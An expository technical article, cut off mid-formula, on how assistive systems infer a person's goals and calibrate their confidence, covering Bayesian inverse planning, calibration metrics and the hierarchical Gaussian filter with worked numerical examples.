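# Hierarchical Precision and Volatility Models for Judging How Sure to Be of Another Person's Intentions

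## What it means to be confident about someone's intention

Goal inference means working out what a person is trying to achieve from what they do. Machines that help people depend on it. For example, if someone has difficulty steering a cursor, an assistant that can tell which target they want can take over part of the steering, which engineers call shared autonomy. The assistant has to choose a target and decide how sure to be of it. It gives no help if it is too unsure, but if it is too sure, it moves the cursor towards something the person never wanted or no longer wants. Hierarchical models of precision and volatility are statistical tools for deciding how sure to be. They let a machine learn from the person's behaviour how reliable its inference is and how soon it may go out of date.

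*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a cursor assistant of this kind. It starts from a list of possible targets and compares the direction of each human input with the best direction towards each target. The smaller the angle between them, the more probable the target becomes. The researchers fitted the model to 1,968 cursor paths with known goals and tested it on 194 others. It picked the right target in 74.6% of cases after a quarter of the path, 91.2% after half and 98.7% after three quarters. These figures don't measure whether the assistant was right nine times in ten when it gave a target a 90% probability. The researchers addressed that separately by correcting the stated probabilities afterwards against another dataset.

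### Bayes' rule and the roughly rational person

The arithmetic behind such an assistant is Bayes' rule. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, wrote it for an observer who watches someone move about:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions, environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal, environment}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

The prior is the probability of each goal before the person acts. It also defines the goal set, the goals the agent considers possible. The likelihood is how probable the observed actions would be if the person had a given goal. The agent multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each goal, then rescales the results so they add up to one. This gives the posterior, the agent's belief after watching.

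The likelihood needs a generative model, an account of how a hidden goal produces visible behaviour. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, in which people tend to take good actions and sometimes take worse ones:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a,g)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a',g)}}$$

Here Q is the value of action a in situation s for someone with goal g. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), for example, the value of a movement is the distance it gains towards the goal minus a penalty for effort. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly the person favours higher-value actions. All actions are equally likely when β = 0, and the person always takes the best one in the limit as β goes to infinity.

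β also fixes how much each action counts as evidence. Suppose there are only two possible steps, one towards goal A and one towards goal B, and the step that serves the person's goal is worth Δ more than the other. Then the formula reduces to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)) for the fitting step, and each step multiplies the odds between the goals by e^(βΔ). A person who takes the fitting step with probability 0.8 has βΔ = ln 4, so each step shifts the odds by a factor of four. A designer who sets β at twice its true value squares that factor, and with it the odds after any number of steps.

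The model has known weaknesses. It treats every departure from the best path as an independent error, but someone following a bad plan makes many wrong moves in a row. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, therefore modelled the planning itself, including dead ends and backtracking, and inferred goals even from failed attempts. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), where an assistant helps a simulated person build a structure, the assistants trained with rational or Boltzmann-rational models of the person did worst. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, proposed interpreting β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person. A low β can then mean that the person is behaving sensibly for reasons that the robot's model leaves out.

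Some steps don't help distinguish one goal from another. In one of Baker and colleagues' mazes, the shortest routes to two goals went round the same wall, and people rated the goals about equally likely until the moving figure had passed it. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) calls the places where different goals require different actions "critical decision points". If these points come late in the path, the goal becomes clear late too. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), a Boltzmann model that closely matched how the simulated agents moved still identified the right goal only 34.8% of the time at half the path, and 67.7% at nine tenths.

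### Precision, and why a tidy model of people can be too sure

Some intentions are quantities rather than items on a list, such as the spot on a table where someone means to put down a cup. A belief about a quantity has a mean, which is the best estimate, and a variance, which is the spread around it. Precision is the inverse of the variance. Suppose the agent's belief about the spot has a variance of 4 cm² (precision 0.25) and the person's hand movement indicates the spot with a variance of 1 cm² (precision 1). Under Bayes' rule, the agent moves its estimate by a share of the prediction error, the gap between what it observed and what it predicted. This share, called the learning rate, is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. If the agent overstated the precision of its own belief tenfold, the learning rate would fall to 29% and the estimate would lag behind the hand. The hierarchical Gaussian filter, which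 the next section explains, learns quantities of this kind from the data.

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which agents perceive and act so as to minimise free energy, a computable bound on how surprising their observations are. A system that models other people this way treats everything they do as an attempt to reach outcomes they prefer. It therefore counts even a stumble, or an errand missing from its model, as evidence for some preference on its list. Each action counts for more when the system ascribes a higher policy precision γ to the person, meaning that their choices follow expected free energy more strongly.

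How an agent gauges its own reliability can add to the problem. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, built agents that hold many hypotheses about a partner and rely on them to the degree that they predict the same next action. Agreement is a reasonable sign that evidence has accumulated, but all the hypotheses use the same formula for how partners behave, and if that formula is wrong, they can all make the same wrong prediction.

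### Ten steps towards A

An agent whose model assumes a fixed goal quickly becomes sure of a person's goal, but is then slow to notice a change. Suppose the person has one of two goals, A or B, equally likely at the start. Each step fits the person's goal with probability 0.8, so a step towards A is four times as likely from someone who wants A as from someone who wants B. After ten steps towards A, the odds in favour of A are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, to one. If the person then changes their mind and walks towards B, each new step only divides those odds by four, because the model doesn't allow for a change of goal.

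| Steps towards B since the change | Odds of A to B | Probability on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 99.9999% |
| 3 | 16,384 to 1 | 99.99% |
| 6 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 9 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 13 | 1 to 64 | 1.5% |

After ten steps towards A, it takes at least ten steps towards B to return to even odds, and after a hundred it takes at least a hundred. A person who now wants B still steps towards A one time in five, so returning to even odds after ten steps towards A takes about seventeen steps on average.

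A million to one would be the right odds if the person's goal never changed and each step were an independent draw. The overconfidence comes entirely from those two assumptions.

People judge others' goals more like a model that allows goals to change than like the fixed-goal filter. Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants animated figures in mazes with three marked goals. In one animation, the figure went round a wall instead of through a gap that was the short way to goal B, which was evidence against B. The figure then turned towards B. Participants switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still favoured A because of the earlier path. Across all the animations, the fixed-goal model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.82, compared with 0.97 for a model that allowed goals to change. When a second group saw the whole path and judged the figure's earlier goal, the correlations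 were 0.57 and 0.95.

In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model matched people best at β = 0.5 and the changing-goal model at β = 2.0. The fixed-goal model needed the lower value, which means a more erratic walker, because it had no other way to account for a detour.

### Noise, a change of mind, or a wrong model

Baker and colleagues open their paper with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically toward the same place, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand the observer didn't know about, such as posting a letter. Any agent that sees a surprising action faces the same three possibilities, and each calls for a different response. If the action was noise, meaning random variation while the intention stays the same, the agent should keep its belief about the goal roughly unchanged. If the person changed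 their mind, it should discount the old evidence and learn quickly from the new. If the agent's model is wrong, none of the goals it lists deserves much confidence, and the agent should widen its predictions, ask, or keep out of the way. The robot in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) follows a simple rule for this last case and gives no help when the person's input points away from the action that every listed goal would require.

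A robot's model of a person can be wrong even if it includes the person's goal. In one of Fisac and colleagues' tests, people walked to the destination the robot expected, but they went around a coffee spill that was missing from its model.

An agent can also be unable to represent one of the possible explanations for a move. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. In their version, chance sometimes flips a player's intended move. An agent whose model contains only the moves actually made cannot represent "meant to cooperate and slipped", so it retaliates too much. An agent that treats intentions as hidden variables can weigh both explanations, and which one it favors depends on its prior. With a flip rate of 10%, an agent that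 gave its partner a 95% chance of cooperative intent should assign a 68% probability to a slip after one defection. An agent that started from 85% should assign only 39%. In general, a slip is the more likely explanation for a single defection only if the prior probability of cooperative intent exceeds one minus the flip rate.

It is possible, at least in outline, to have separate measures for a change of goal, noise and a wrong model. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) measures how far the belief about the goal moves during a trial, how far the belief about β moves, and how improbable an observation is under the model as a whole. These correspond to the three explanations in that order, but only roughly, because a slip by someone the agent takes to be very efficient will also move the belief about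 the goal. The system did well at the benchmark's task of telling expected behaviour from unexpected (99.7% of pairs right where the figure's preference was at issue). However, it multiplied the three measures into one plausibility rating, so the score does not show that it could identify the cause of a surprise.

### Calibration and how to measure it

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) defines this formally as P(y = 1 | p = q) = q for every q, where y is 1 if the claim is true and p is the stated probability.

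The standard way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, which groups claims into bins by stated confidence and plots the share of claims in each bin that turned out true. With perfect calibration, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The expected calibration error is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of claims.

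Two other measures score each claim separately. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the true outcome. Lower is better for both. Three steps after the change of mind in the example, the fixed-goal filter gives B, the true goal, a probability of 1 in 16,385. Its Brier score is then almost exactly 1, the worst possible, and its log score is 9.7. An agent that answered "fifty-fifty" would score 0.25 and 0.69. Because the log score has no upper limit, it separates a filter that puts 99.99% on the wrong goal from one that puts 99.9999% on it, while their Brier scores are almost the same.

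The Brier score mixes calibration with something else. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the decomposition:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{uncertainty} + \text{reliability} - \text{resolution}$$

Reliability measures calibration. It is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency in each bin of the diagram, weighted by the bin's share of the claims, and zero is perfect. Resolution is the same weighted average for the squared gap between each bin's observed frequency and f, the frequency over all claims. It is large when the agent separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), which depends only on the cases. A Brier score of 0 requires the agent to be certain and correct every time, and a perfectly calibrated agent will usually score above 0, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out. *Does Calibration Affect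 Human Actions?* (2025) is therefore too loose in equating a score of 0 with perfect calibration.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing one case from another. In a data set from *Knowing the Store* (2026), where the event occurred in 5.95% of cases, a forecaster that answers 5.95% every time has a calibration error of 0.0000 and a Brier score of 0.0560, all of it from the uncertainty term of the score's decomposition. A system that infers a person's goal could likewise be calibrated by reporting how often people choose each goal, without using that person's behavior.

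Accurate predictions are not necessarily well calibrated. *HB-PVI* (2026) studies systems that recognise people's activities, and compares predictions of how much each of four ways of adapting such a system to a user will help. The predictions for the option with the lowest error were overconfident across almost the whole range of their reliability curve.

A model can fit behaviour well without identifying the intention behind it, because many goals can produce the same actions. One of Albarracin and colleagues' agents predicted a partner that always defects with a Brier score of 0.001. In the same game, pairs of agents that valued each other's losses defected together in 100.0% of rounds, and self-interested pairs did so in 99.9%. An observer could predict either pair's actions almost perfectly without knowing whether the motive was spite or indifference. The correlation of 0.97 in the maze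 experiment also needs careful interpretation, because it measures agreement with human observers, whose own confidence may not have been calibrated.

Good average calibration can hide overconfidence just after a person changes their mind, when they most need an assistant to hesitate. Suppose an assistant puts 95% on its chosen goal at 1,000 moments and is right at 950 of them. Its point on a reliability diagram falls exactly on the diagonal. But if the other 50 moments are exactly those just after someone changed their mind, the assistant was wrong every time in that situation despite its 95% confidence. A test of calibration under change therefore has to score those moments separately.

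## How the hierarchical Gaussian filter tracks a changing intention

The fixed-goal agent in the ten-step example was slow to notice a change of mind because its model did not allow the goal to change. The hierarchical Gaussian filter (HGF) allows for change and estimates its rate from the data. *A Bayesian Foundation for Individual Learning Under Uncertainty* (Mathys, Daunizeau and colleagues, 2011) introduced the HGF with three levels, and *Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* (Mathys, Lomakina and colleagues, 2014) extended it to any number of levels. Researchers mostly use it to describe how people learn, but a machine can run the same equations.

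Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, and before each choice an adviser recommends one of them. The adviser may want to help or to mislead, and this intention may change. After each choice, the agent learns whether the advice was right. A later section describes psychology experiments that put people in the agent's position.

### The generative model

The three-level filter for yes-or-no observations assumes that tips come about as follows, where k counts the tips and N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v:

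$$P(x_1^{(k)} = 1) = s(x_2^{(k)}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x_2^{(k)}}}$$

$$x_2^{(k)} \sim N\left(x_2^{(k-1)},\; e^{\kappa x_3^{(k)} + \omega}\right)$$

$$x_3^{(k)} \sim N\left(x_3^{(k-1)},\; \vartheta\right)$$

The bottom level, x₁, is 1 if the tip is accurate and 0 if it is misleading. The middle level, x₂, is the adviser's tendency to help, expressed as the log-odds of an accurate tip. The tip is accurate half the time when x₂ is 0, about 88% of the time when it is 2, and about 12% of the time when it is −2. Each new value of x₂ equals the old one plus a random step up or down.

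The top level, x₃, controls how big those steps are. It is the log-volatility of the tendency, and it also changes over time. When x₃ is high, the adviser's tendency can change a lot from one tip to the next, so old tips are a poor guide to the next one.

Three constants complete the model. The constant ω is the part of the log-volatility that stays the same over time, and κ sets how strongly x₃ raises or lowers the log-volatility. If κ = 1, raising x₃ by 0.69 doubles the variance of the steps. The constant ϑ is the variance of x₃'s own steps, so it limits how quickly volatility can change. *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (2016), a study of learning under stress, used these constants in a typical way, estimating ω and ϑ separately for each participant from their choices. The resulting model explained the choices better than the other learning models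 the study tried, including the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

Values of x₃ are meaningful only in combination with κ and ω, because adding 1 to every x₃ and subtracting κ from ω leaves every prediction unchanged. Mathys and colleagues therefore advise fixing two of three quantities (κ, ω and the starting estimate of x₃) if the choices under study don't depend directly on the volatility estimate. In the example below, κ = 1 and ω = −3. If x₃ is 0, steps have a variance of e⁻³, or about 0.05, and a typical step changes an adviser's accuracy from 88% to about 86% or 90%. If x₃ is 3, the variance is 1, and a typical step changes the accuracy from 88% to 73% or 95%.

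### From Bayes' rule to one-step updates

The agent sees only x₁ and has to infer x₂ and x₃. Exact Bayesian inference would average over every path that the tendency and its volatility could have taken, and that average has no simple formula. The HGF instead treats the agent's beliefs about the levels as independent (a mean-field approximation), so it can update one while holding the others fixed. It also assumes that the belief at each upper level is Gaussian, with mean μ and precision π. Here σ = 1/π is the variance, not the standard deviation.

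At level 2, the logarithm of the belief after a tip is, up to a constant,

$$I(x_2) = x_1 \ln s(x_2) + (1 - x_1)\ln\left(1 - s(x_2)\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\hat\pi_2\left(x_2 - \mu_2^{(k-1)}\right)^2$$

The first two terms measure how well each possible tendency accounts for the tip. The last is what the agent believed beforehand, and a hat marks a prediction made before the tip arrives. The curve isn't quite a parabola, as it would be for a Gaussian, so the filter replaces it with the parabola that has the same slope and curvature at the old estimate. The peak of the parabola becomes the new mean, and its curvature gives the new precision. That produces the level-2 updates:

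$$\hat\mu_1 = s(\mu_2^{(k-1)}), \qquad \delta_1 = x_1 - \hat\mu_1$$

$$\hat\pi_2 = \frac{1}{\sigma_2^{(k-1)} + v}, \qquad v = e^{\kappa\mu_3^{(k-1)} + \omega}$$

$$\pi_2 = \hat\pi_2 + \hat\mu_1(1 - \hat\mu_1), \qquad \mu_2 = \mu_2^{(k-1)} + \frac{\delta_1}{\pi_2}$$

Here μ̂₁ is the expected accuracy of the next tip, and δ₁ is the prediction error. The predicted precision π̂₂ is lower than the old precision because the agent adds v, the variance of the drift it expects, to the uncertainty it already had. The tip then raises the precision by μ̂₁(1 − μ̂₁), which is largest (0.25) when the agent expects the adviser to be right half the time and falls towards zero as it expects the adviser to be always right or always wrong. The mean moves by the prediction error divided by the new precision, so 1/π₂ acts as the learning rate. This rate can exceed 1 because it converts an error in probability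 into a shift in log-odds.

Volatility affects the update only through v. If the agent thinks the adviser's tendency is changing fast, v is large, which lowers π̂₂, so the same prediction error moves the estimate further.

At level 3 the agent asks how far its belief about the tendency has just moved, compared with how far it expected the tendency to be from its old estimate. The same parabola method gives:

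$$\delta_2 = \hat\pi_2\left[\sigma_2 + \left(\mu_2 - \mu_2^{(k-1)}\right)^2\right] - 1$$

$$\hat\pi_3 = \frac{1}{\sigma_3^{(k-1)} + \vartheta}, \qquad w = v\,\hat\pi_2$$

$$\pi_3 = \hat\pi_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa^2 w\left[w + (2w - 1)\delta_2\right], \qquad \mu_3 = \mu_3^{(k-1)} + \frac{\kappa w}{2\pi_3}\,\delta_2$$

The volatility prediction error δ₂ compares two variances. The bracket gives the variance the agent finds after the tip, which is its remaining uncertainty σ₂ plus the squared distance its estimate moved. Multiplying by π̂₂ divides this by the variance the agent had predicted. If the two variances are equal, δ₂ is zero. A positive δ₂ means the estimate moved further than the agent expected, which is evidence that the adviser is more changeable than the agent thought. A negative δ₂ is evidence of stability.

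The weight w is the share of the predicted variance that comes from drift rather than from the agent's existing uncertainty. If w is small, that existing uncertainty could explain a surprise at level 2, so the surprise is weak evidence about volatility and μ₃ hardly changes. The precision π̂₃ is calculated like π̂₂ at the level below, with ϑ as the expected drift.

### One misleading tip

An agent with μ₂ = 2 and σ₂ = 0.5 expects 88% of tips to be accurate. If the next tip is misleading, the prediction error δ₁ is 0 − 0.881 = −0.881.

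If the agent believes the adviser is stable (μ₃ = 0), the drift variance v is 0.050. The predicted variance is 0.550, so the predicted precision π̂₂ is 1.819. The tip adds 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105 to the precision, so π₂ is 1.924. The estimate μ₂ falls by 0.881/1.924 = 0.458, to 1.542, and the expected accuracy of the next tip is s(1.542), or 0.82.

If an agent believes the adviser is volatile (μ₃ = 3), v is 1, the predicted variance is 1.5 and π̂₂ is 0.667. With the same 0.105 added, π₂ is 0.772. The estimate falls by 0.881/0.772 = 1.141, to 0.859, and the expected accuracy drops to 0.70. Both agents saw the same tip and began with the same expectation, so this agent lost more than twice as much confidence in the next tip only because it believed the adviser changes faster.

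The tip also tells the first agent something about volatility. Its variance after the tip is σ₂ = 1/1.924 = 0.520, and the squared movement of its estimate is 0.458² = 0.210. The volatility prediction error is therefore

$$\delta_2 = \frac{0.520 + 0.210}{0.550} - 1 \approx 0.33$$

How far this moves μ₃ depends on the agent's uncertainty at level 3. Mathys and colleagues ran a simulation with κ = 1 and ω = −3, as here, and with σ₃ = 1 at the start and ϑ = 0.7. With those values π̂₃ is 0.588, w is 0.091 and π₃ is 0.580. The estimate μ₃ then rises by 0.091 × 0.327/(2 × 0.580), or about 0.026. The agent now expects steps whose variance is under 3% larger than before, which makes almost no difference to how it treats the next tip. (Its precision about volatility fell slightly, from 0.588 to 0.580, because the bracket in the formula for π₃ was negative. The next section shows how a much larger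 surprise can make that term break the filter.)

A small response makes sense because an adviser who is right 88% of the time misleads about once in eight tips without having changed. If the tip had been accurate, δ₂ would have been −0.048, so about seven accurate tips offset one misleading tip. The volatility estimate therefore stays roughly the same when an adviser behaves as predicted.

### A run of misleading tips

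Several misleading tips in a row are better evidence of a change. The table shows the same two agents over six such tips, with σ₃ = 1 and ϑ = 0.7 for both.

| Misleading tips in a row | Expected accuracy, starting from μ₃ = 0 | μ₃ | Expected accuracy, starting from μ₃ = 3 | μ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 3.27 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 3.34 |
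| 3 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 3.12 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 3.02 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.93 |

The agent that expects volatility distrusts the adviser after two misleading tips. The other takes six, and learns almost nothing about volatility along the way. Its μ₃ stops rising at 0.10 because by the fifth tip it expects the adviser to be wrong nearly half the time, so another misleading tip is no longer very surprising. Over a short run, then, how quickly the filter follows a change of intention depends mostly on the volatility it assumed beforehand. The top level makes little difference until the history is longer and includes repeated swings.

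Even the slower agent does better than one that assumes a fixed tendency. Without drift, precision only increases with each tip. After another hundred tips from an adviser who is right 88% of the time, σ₂ would shrink from 0.5 to 0.08, and a misleading tip would lower the expected accuracy only from 0.88 to 0.87. With a drift variance of 0.05, σ₂ settles at about 0.66, and a misleading tip lowers the expected accuracy to 0.80. The HGF discounts old evidence at a steady rate, so a long record of good advice doesn't make it increasingly slow to detect a change.

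The filter also becomes less sure the longer it goes without an observation, because Mathys and colleagues multiply the drift variance by the time since the last one. If the stable-adviser agent above hears nothing for ten times the usual interval, its predicted variance grows from 0.55 to 1.00, and the misleading tip lowers its expected accuracy to 0.77 instead of 0.82. An assistant that hasn't seen someone for a while should likewise become less sure of its old conclusions about them.

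### Which quantity is the confidence in the intention

Several of the filter's numbers could be called its confidence, but they measure different things. The expected accuracy μ̂₁ is the forecast probability that the next tip will be right. An observer can check it directly against later tips with the calibration measures from the previous section. But μ̂₁ can be 50% either because the agent knows the adviser is guessing or because it has no idea what the adviser wants.

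The precision of the belief about x₂ distinguishes those cases, so it serves as the measure of confidence in the intention. After a tip, this precision is π₂. Before relying on the next tip, the agent should use π̂₂, which allows for the chance that the adviser has changed since the last one. The volatility estimate μ₃ is a forecast of how soon this confidence will go out of date, and π₃ is the agent's confidence in that forecast.

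μ₂ and the precision also give the probability that the adviser is more likely to help than to mislead (x₂ > 0). Before the misleading tip, both agents expected 88% accuracy, but the one that believed the adviser was stable gave x₂ > 0 a probability of more than 99%, while the other gave it 95%. After the tip, these probabilities fell to 98% and 77%. They are harder to test than μ̂₁ because nobody observes x₂ in ordinary life. Testing them requires a simulation, or an experiment in which the researchers know what the adviser was trying to do.

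μ̂₁ is also slightly biased because the filter computes it from the mean of its belief about x₂ and ignores the spread. The filter gives 0.88 for both agents, but averaging over the whole belief would give 0.86 for the agent that believes in stability and 0.83 for the agent that believes in volatility. An agent's forecast of behaviour tends to be more overconfident when it is less certain about the intention.

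There is some evidence that people's choices track this kind of uncertainty. Mathys and colleagues fitted the HGF to 320 choices by one participant in a learning task, using three different assumptions about how consistently the participant followed the filter's best guess. The approximate log evidence, which rewards fit and penalises complexity, was −196.2 when consistency was constant, −188.8 when it fell as μ₃ rose, and −189.6 when it followed π̂₂. The second version was therefore about 1,500 times better supported than the first. The second and third scored too closely to tell apart, which is unsurprising because μ₃ largely determines π̂₂. With only one participant, the study shows that the comparison works but can't establish how people in general behave.

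### Networks of nodes

In the original filter, a higher level can only change the speed at which a lower level moves. Weber, Waade and colleagues (2023), in *The generalized Hierarchical Gaussian Filter*, also let it change the direction. They treat each belief as a node in a network, and nodes higher up are "parents" of the nodes they influence. With one parent of each kind, a quantity x_a follows

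$$x_a^{(k)} \sim N\left(\lambda x_a^{(k-1)} + \rho + c\,x_b^{(k)},\; e^{\kappa x_v^{(k)} + \omega}\right)$$

The value parent x_b pushes x_a up or down with strength c, and the volatility parent x_v sets the size of x_a's random steps. The constant ρ adds a steady drift, and a λ below 1 pulls x_a back towards a typical level. For the adviser, a value parent might be how much he gains when the agent does well. If his bonus starts to depend on the agent's success, the agent should expect better advice. From a volatility parent, the agent could only predict that the advice will change, not whether it will get better or worse. With λ below 1, the agent could represent an adviser who has bad days but returns to his usual honesty.

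Value parents learn from the ordinary prediction error δ_a, the difference between where the agent now places x_a and where it had predicted it to be:

$$\pi_b = \hat\pi_b + c^2\hat\pi_a, \qquad \mu_b = \hat\mu_b + \frac{c\,\hat\pi_a}{\pi_b}\,\delta_a$$

The prediction error appears in the formula for the mean but not in the one for the precision, so an observation makes the agent surer of x_b by the same amount whether it fitted the prediction or contradicted it. Baskakovs, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters*, point out that in a network with value parents only, precision settles at a level that depends on the network's structure and not on how well it predicts. Surprise can lower confidence only if the network also has volatility coupling. This is the strongest reason to keep a volatility parent in the model when an agent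 has to notice that it has misread someone.

#### Learning how noisy an input is

The adviser's tips were plainly right or wrong, but many signals of intention are unclear, such as the direction of a hand reaching across a table. The agent then needs to know how noisy the signal is. Mathys and colleagues simulated two agents that received the same noisy inputs about a yes-or-no state. One assumed the correct noise variance of 0.1 and attributed most of the fluctuations to noise, and its volatility estimate kept falling. The other assumed a variance of 0.001, reacted to the fluctuations and arrived at a higher volatility estimate.

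Weber and colleagues let the agent learn the noise instead of assuming it. They attach the equivalent of a volatility parent to the observation itself. They call it a noise parent because an observation has no past value to drift from, so its variance is just noise around the hidden quantity. In their demonstration, an agent located an object from two cues whose noise changed over time. When one cue became unreliable, at about trial 25, the agent began to rely more on the other. When both became noisy, from about trial 90, the precision of its belief about the location fell. Telling noise from change is harder with only one signal, as a later section explains.

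A second simulation shows that a series of right-or-wrong outcomes reveals little about the probability behind them. The hidden probability jumped several times and then stayed at 50%. With only yes-or-no outcomes, the agent followed the large jumps but had difficulty with a smaller one, and it mistook the steady 50% for a fluctuating probability. When it also received a direct but noisy reading of the probability, its estimate of the probability became steadier and its estimate of volatility fell. An agent that judges an adviser only by whether tips come true has the same problem. A second kind of evidence, such as tone of voice or the adviser's reasons, could help even if it is unreliable.

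#### What a larger network can learn

In each cycle, every node makes a prediction, updates its belief when a message arrives from below, and computes a prediction error for its parents. It also sends them the precision of its prediction, which helps determine how much weight the error gets. Because each node needs only its neighbours' messages, a researcher can add or remove nodes without deriving new equations for the whole network. In one example by Weber and colleagues, two hidden quantities each had their own volatility and also shared a common influence on it. The agent recovered both the individual differences and the shared bursts of volatility. An assistant working with two colleagues could use such a structure to learn that one is more changeable, and that both change their plans more in the week before a deadline.

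However, the structure has to match the available evidence. All value parents of a node receive the same prediction error, and all its volatility parents likewise share one. If an agent adds one parent for the adviser's loyalty and another for his mood, but only ever sees his tips, the parents' starting values and coupling strengths determine how much each is updated. The agent can separate loyalty from mood only if one of them also influences something else it observes.

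Free software implements these networks in Python and Julia. *pyhgf* (Legrand, Weber and colleagues, 2026) describes the Python library. Mathys and Weber, in *Hierarchical gaussian filtering of sufficient statistic time series for active inference*, proposed the HGF as a tool for active-inference agents, though those agents usually represent other people's goals in a different way. eLife's public reviews of *The generalized Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* place the filter in an older family of Bayesian filters for hidden quantities that change over time. The simplest member, the Kalman filter used in engineering, has linear equations and constant volatility. One reviewer praised the work but found its examples "extremely simple" for a method meant to support large networks.

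Baskakovs and colleagues have since built larger networks, stacking HGF nodes in up to eight hidden layers, and trained them to recognise pictures of clothing. With two hidden layers, the HGF networks reached 88.0% to 89.2% accuracy, slightly above standard neural networks of the same size (86.3% to 89.0%). With eight, they were slightly less accurate than the standard networks. In another test, the researchers reshuffled the labels of half the categories every 64 rounds of training, and the HGF networks recovered from each change faster than the standard ones.

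That looks like the ability an agent needs when a person changes their mind, but volatility learning probably doesn't explain it, because the researchers switched off volatility coupling in their main experiments. When they tested it separately, on an artificial task of sorting points into two classes, networks with fixed precision did better, including in the deepest version, which had 16 layers. The volatility parents made the error signals steadier, but they also caused the layers' precisions to drift far apart, and the researchers don't yet have a rule that can adjust the connections properly when this happens.

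### What the filter assumes about the adviser

The HGF assumes that intentions drift gradually. If an adviser turns from helpful to hostile between two tips, with x₂ going from 2 to −2, the step of 4 is 18 standard deviations for the agent that believes in stability, which is practically impossible under its model. The filter still adjusts, but in a series of small moves, and its forecasts are wrong in the meantime. After the switch the adviser is right about 12% of the time, while the forecasts in the table are 0.88, 0.82, 0.75 and 0.67. They would fall even more slowly if the adviser gave an occasional accurate tip. A good average calibration score can hide this overconfidence just after the adviser's change of mind. An agent that expects more volatility is overconfident for less time, but it overreacts to the ordinary mistakes of an adviser who hasn't changed.

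The constants κ, ω and ϑ stay fixed while the filter runs, so someone has to choose them beforehand. A researcher can fit them to a sequence of observations by finding the values that make the sequence least surprising, as Mathys and colleagues note. This gives a machine suitable constants if its user behaves like the people in the earlier data. If ω is too low for a new user, μ₃ can rise to make up for it, but the table shows how slowly that happens when the evidence consists of single tips. Nothing in the filter corrects ϑ or κ. High values of these two aren't a safe default, because the approximation behind the updates fails if either is too large. Mathys and colleagues suggest upper limits of 2 or less in most cases.

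The basic filter tracks a single tendency. It can't represent an adviser who is honest about small choices and misleading about large ones, unless the designer gives the two kinds of choice separate nodes. If small and large choices alternate, the filter models the switches between honest and misleading advice as changes in the adviser's intention, even though his intention has stayed the same.

The tendency is also a rate of accurate tips rather than strictly an intention, and the filter doesn't model how the adviser arrives at them. A well-meaning adviser with bad information and a hostile one who sometimes tells the truth can produce the same sequence of accurate and inaccurate tips, and the filter's belief about both will then be the same, with the same precision. The filter also can't anticipate an adviser who gives accurate tips to gain trust before misleading the agent when it matters.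 Each accurate tip raises μ₂, so the agent trusts him most just before he misleads it.

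## What the filter does with a very large surprise

A large surprise, such as a sudden change of mind, can make the hierarchical Gaussian filter (HGF) fail. Suppose an assistant uses the filter to track the spot where someone means to put down a cup. Its estimate has an uncertainty of about 7 mm, and it predicts that the spot will shift by about 5 mm between observations. Then the person chooses a place 10 cm away, and the estimate jumps there. The filter should raise its estimate of how fast the person's intention can change. The original update formula can instead return a negative precision, which is impossible because variance can't be negative, and the program stops with an error.

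A yes-or-no signal, such as an adviser's tip, rarely causes this. A single tip moves the estimate of the adviser's tendency by less than its predicted variance, so, by the update equations, the volatility prediction error δ₂ is also smaller than that variance. In the earlier example, where an agent that believed its adviser was stable received one misleading tip, δ₂ could not have exceeded 0.55, compared with 133 in the cup example.

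### Why the precision can turn negative

The variational energy is the curve that the filter replaces with a parabola, the logarithm of its belief before the Gaussian approximation. Mathys, Legrand and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Volatility Updates for Hierarchical Gaussian Filtering*, reduce it to a canonical form with three parameters, here renamed v, u and m:

$$J(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(v + e^x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{u}{v + e^x} - \tfrac{1}{4}(x - m)^2$$

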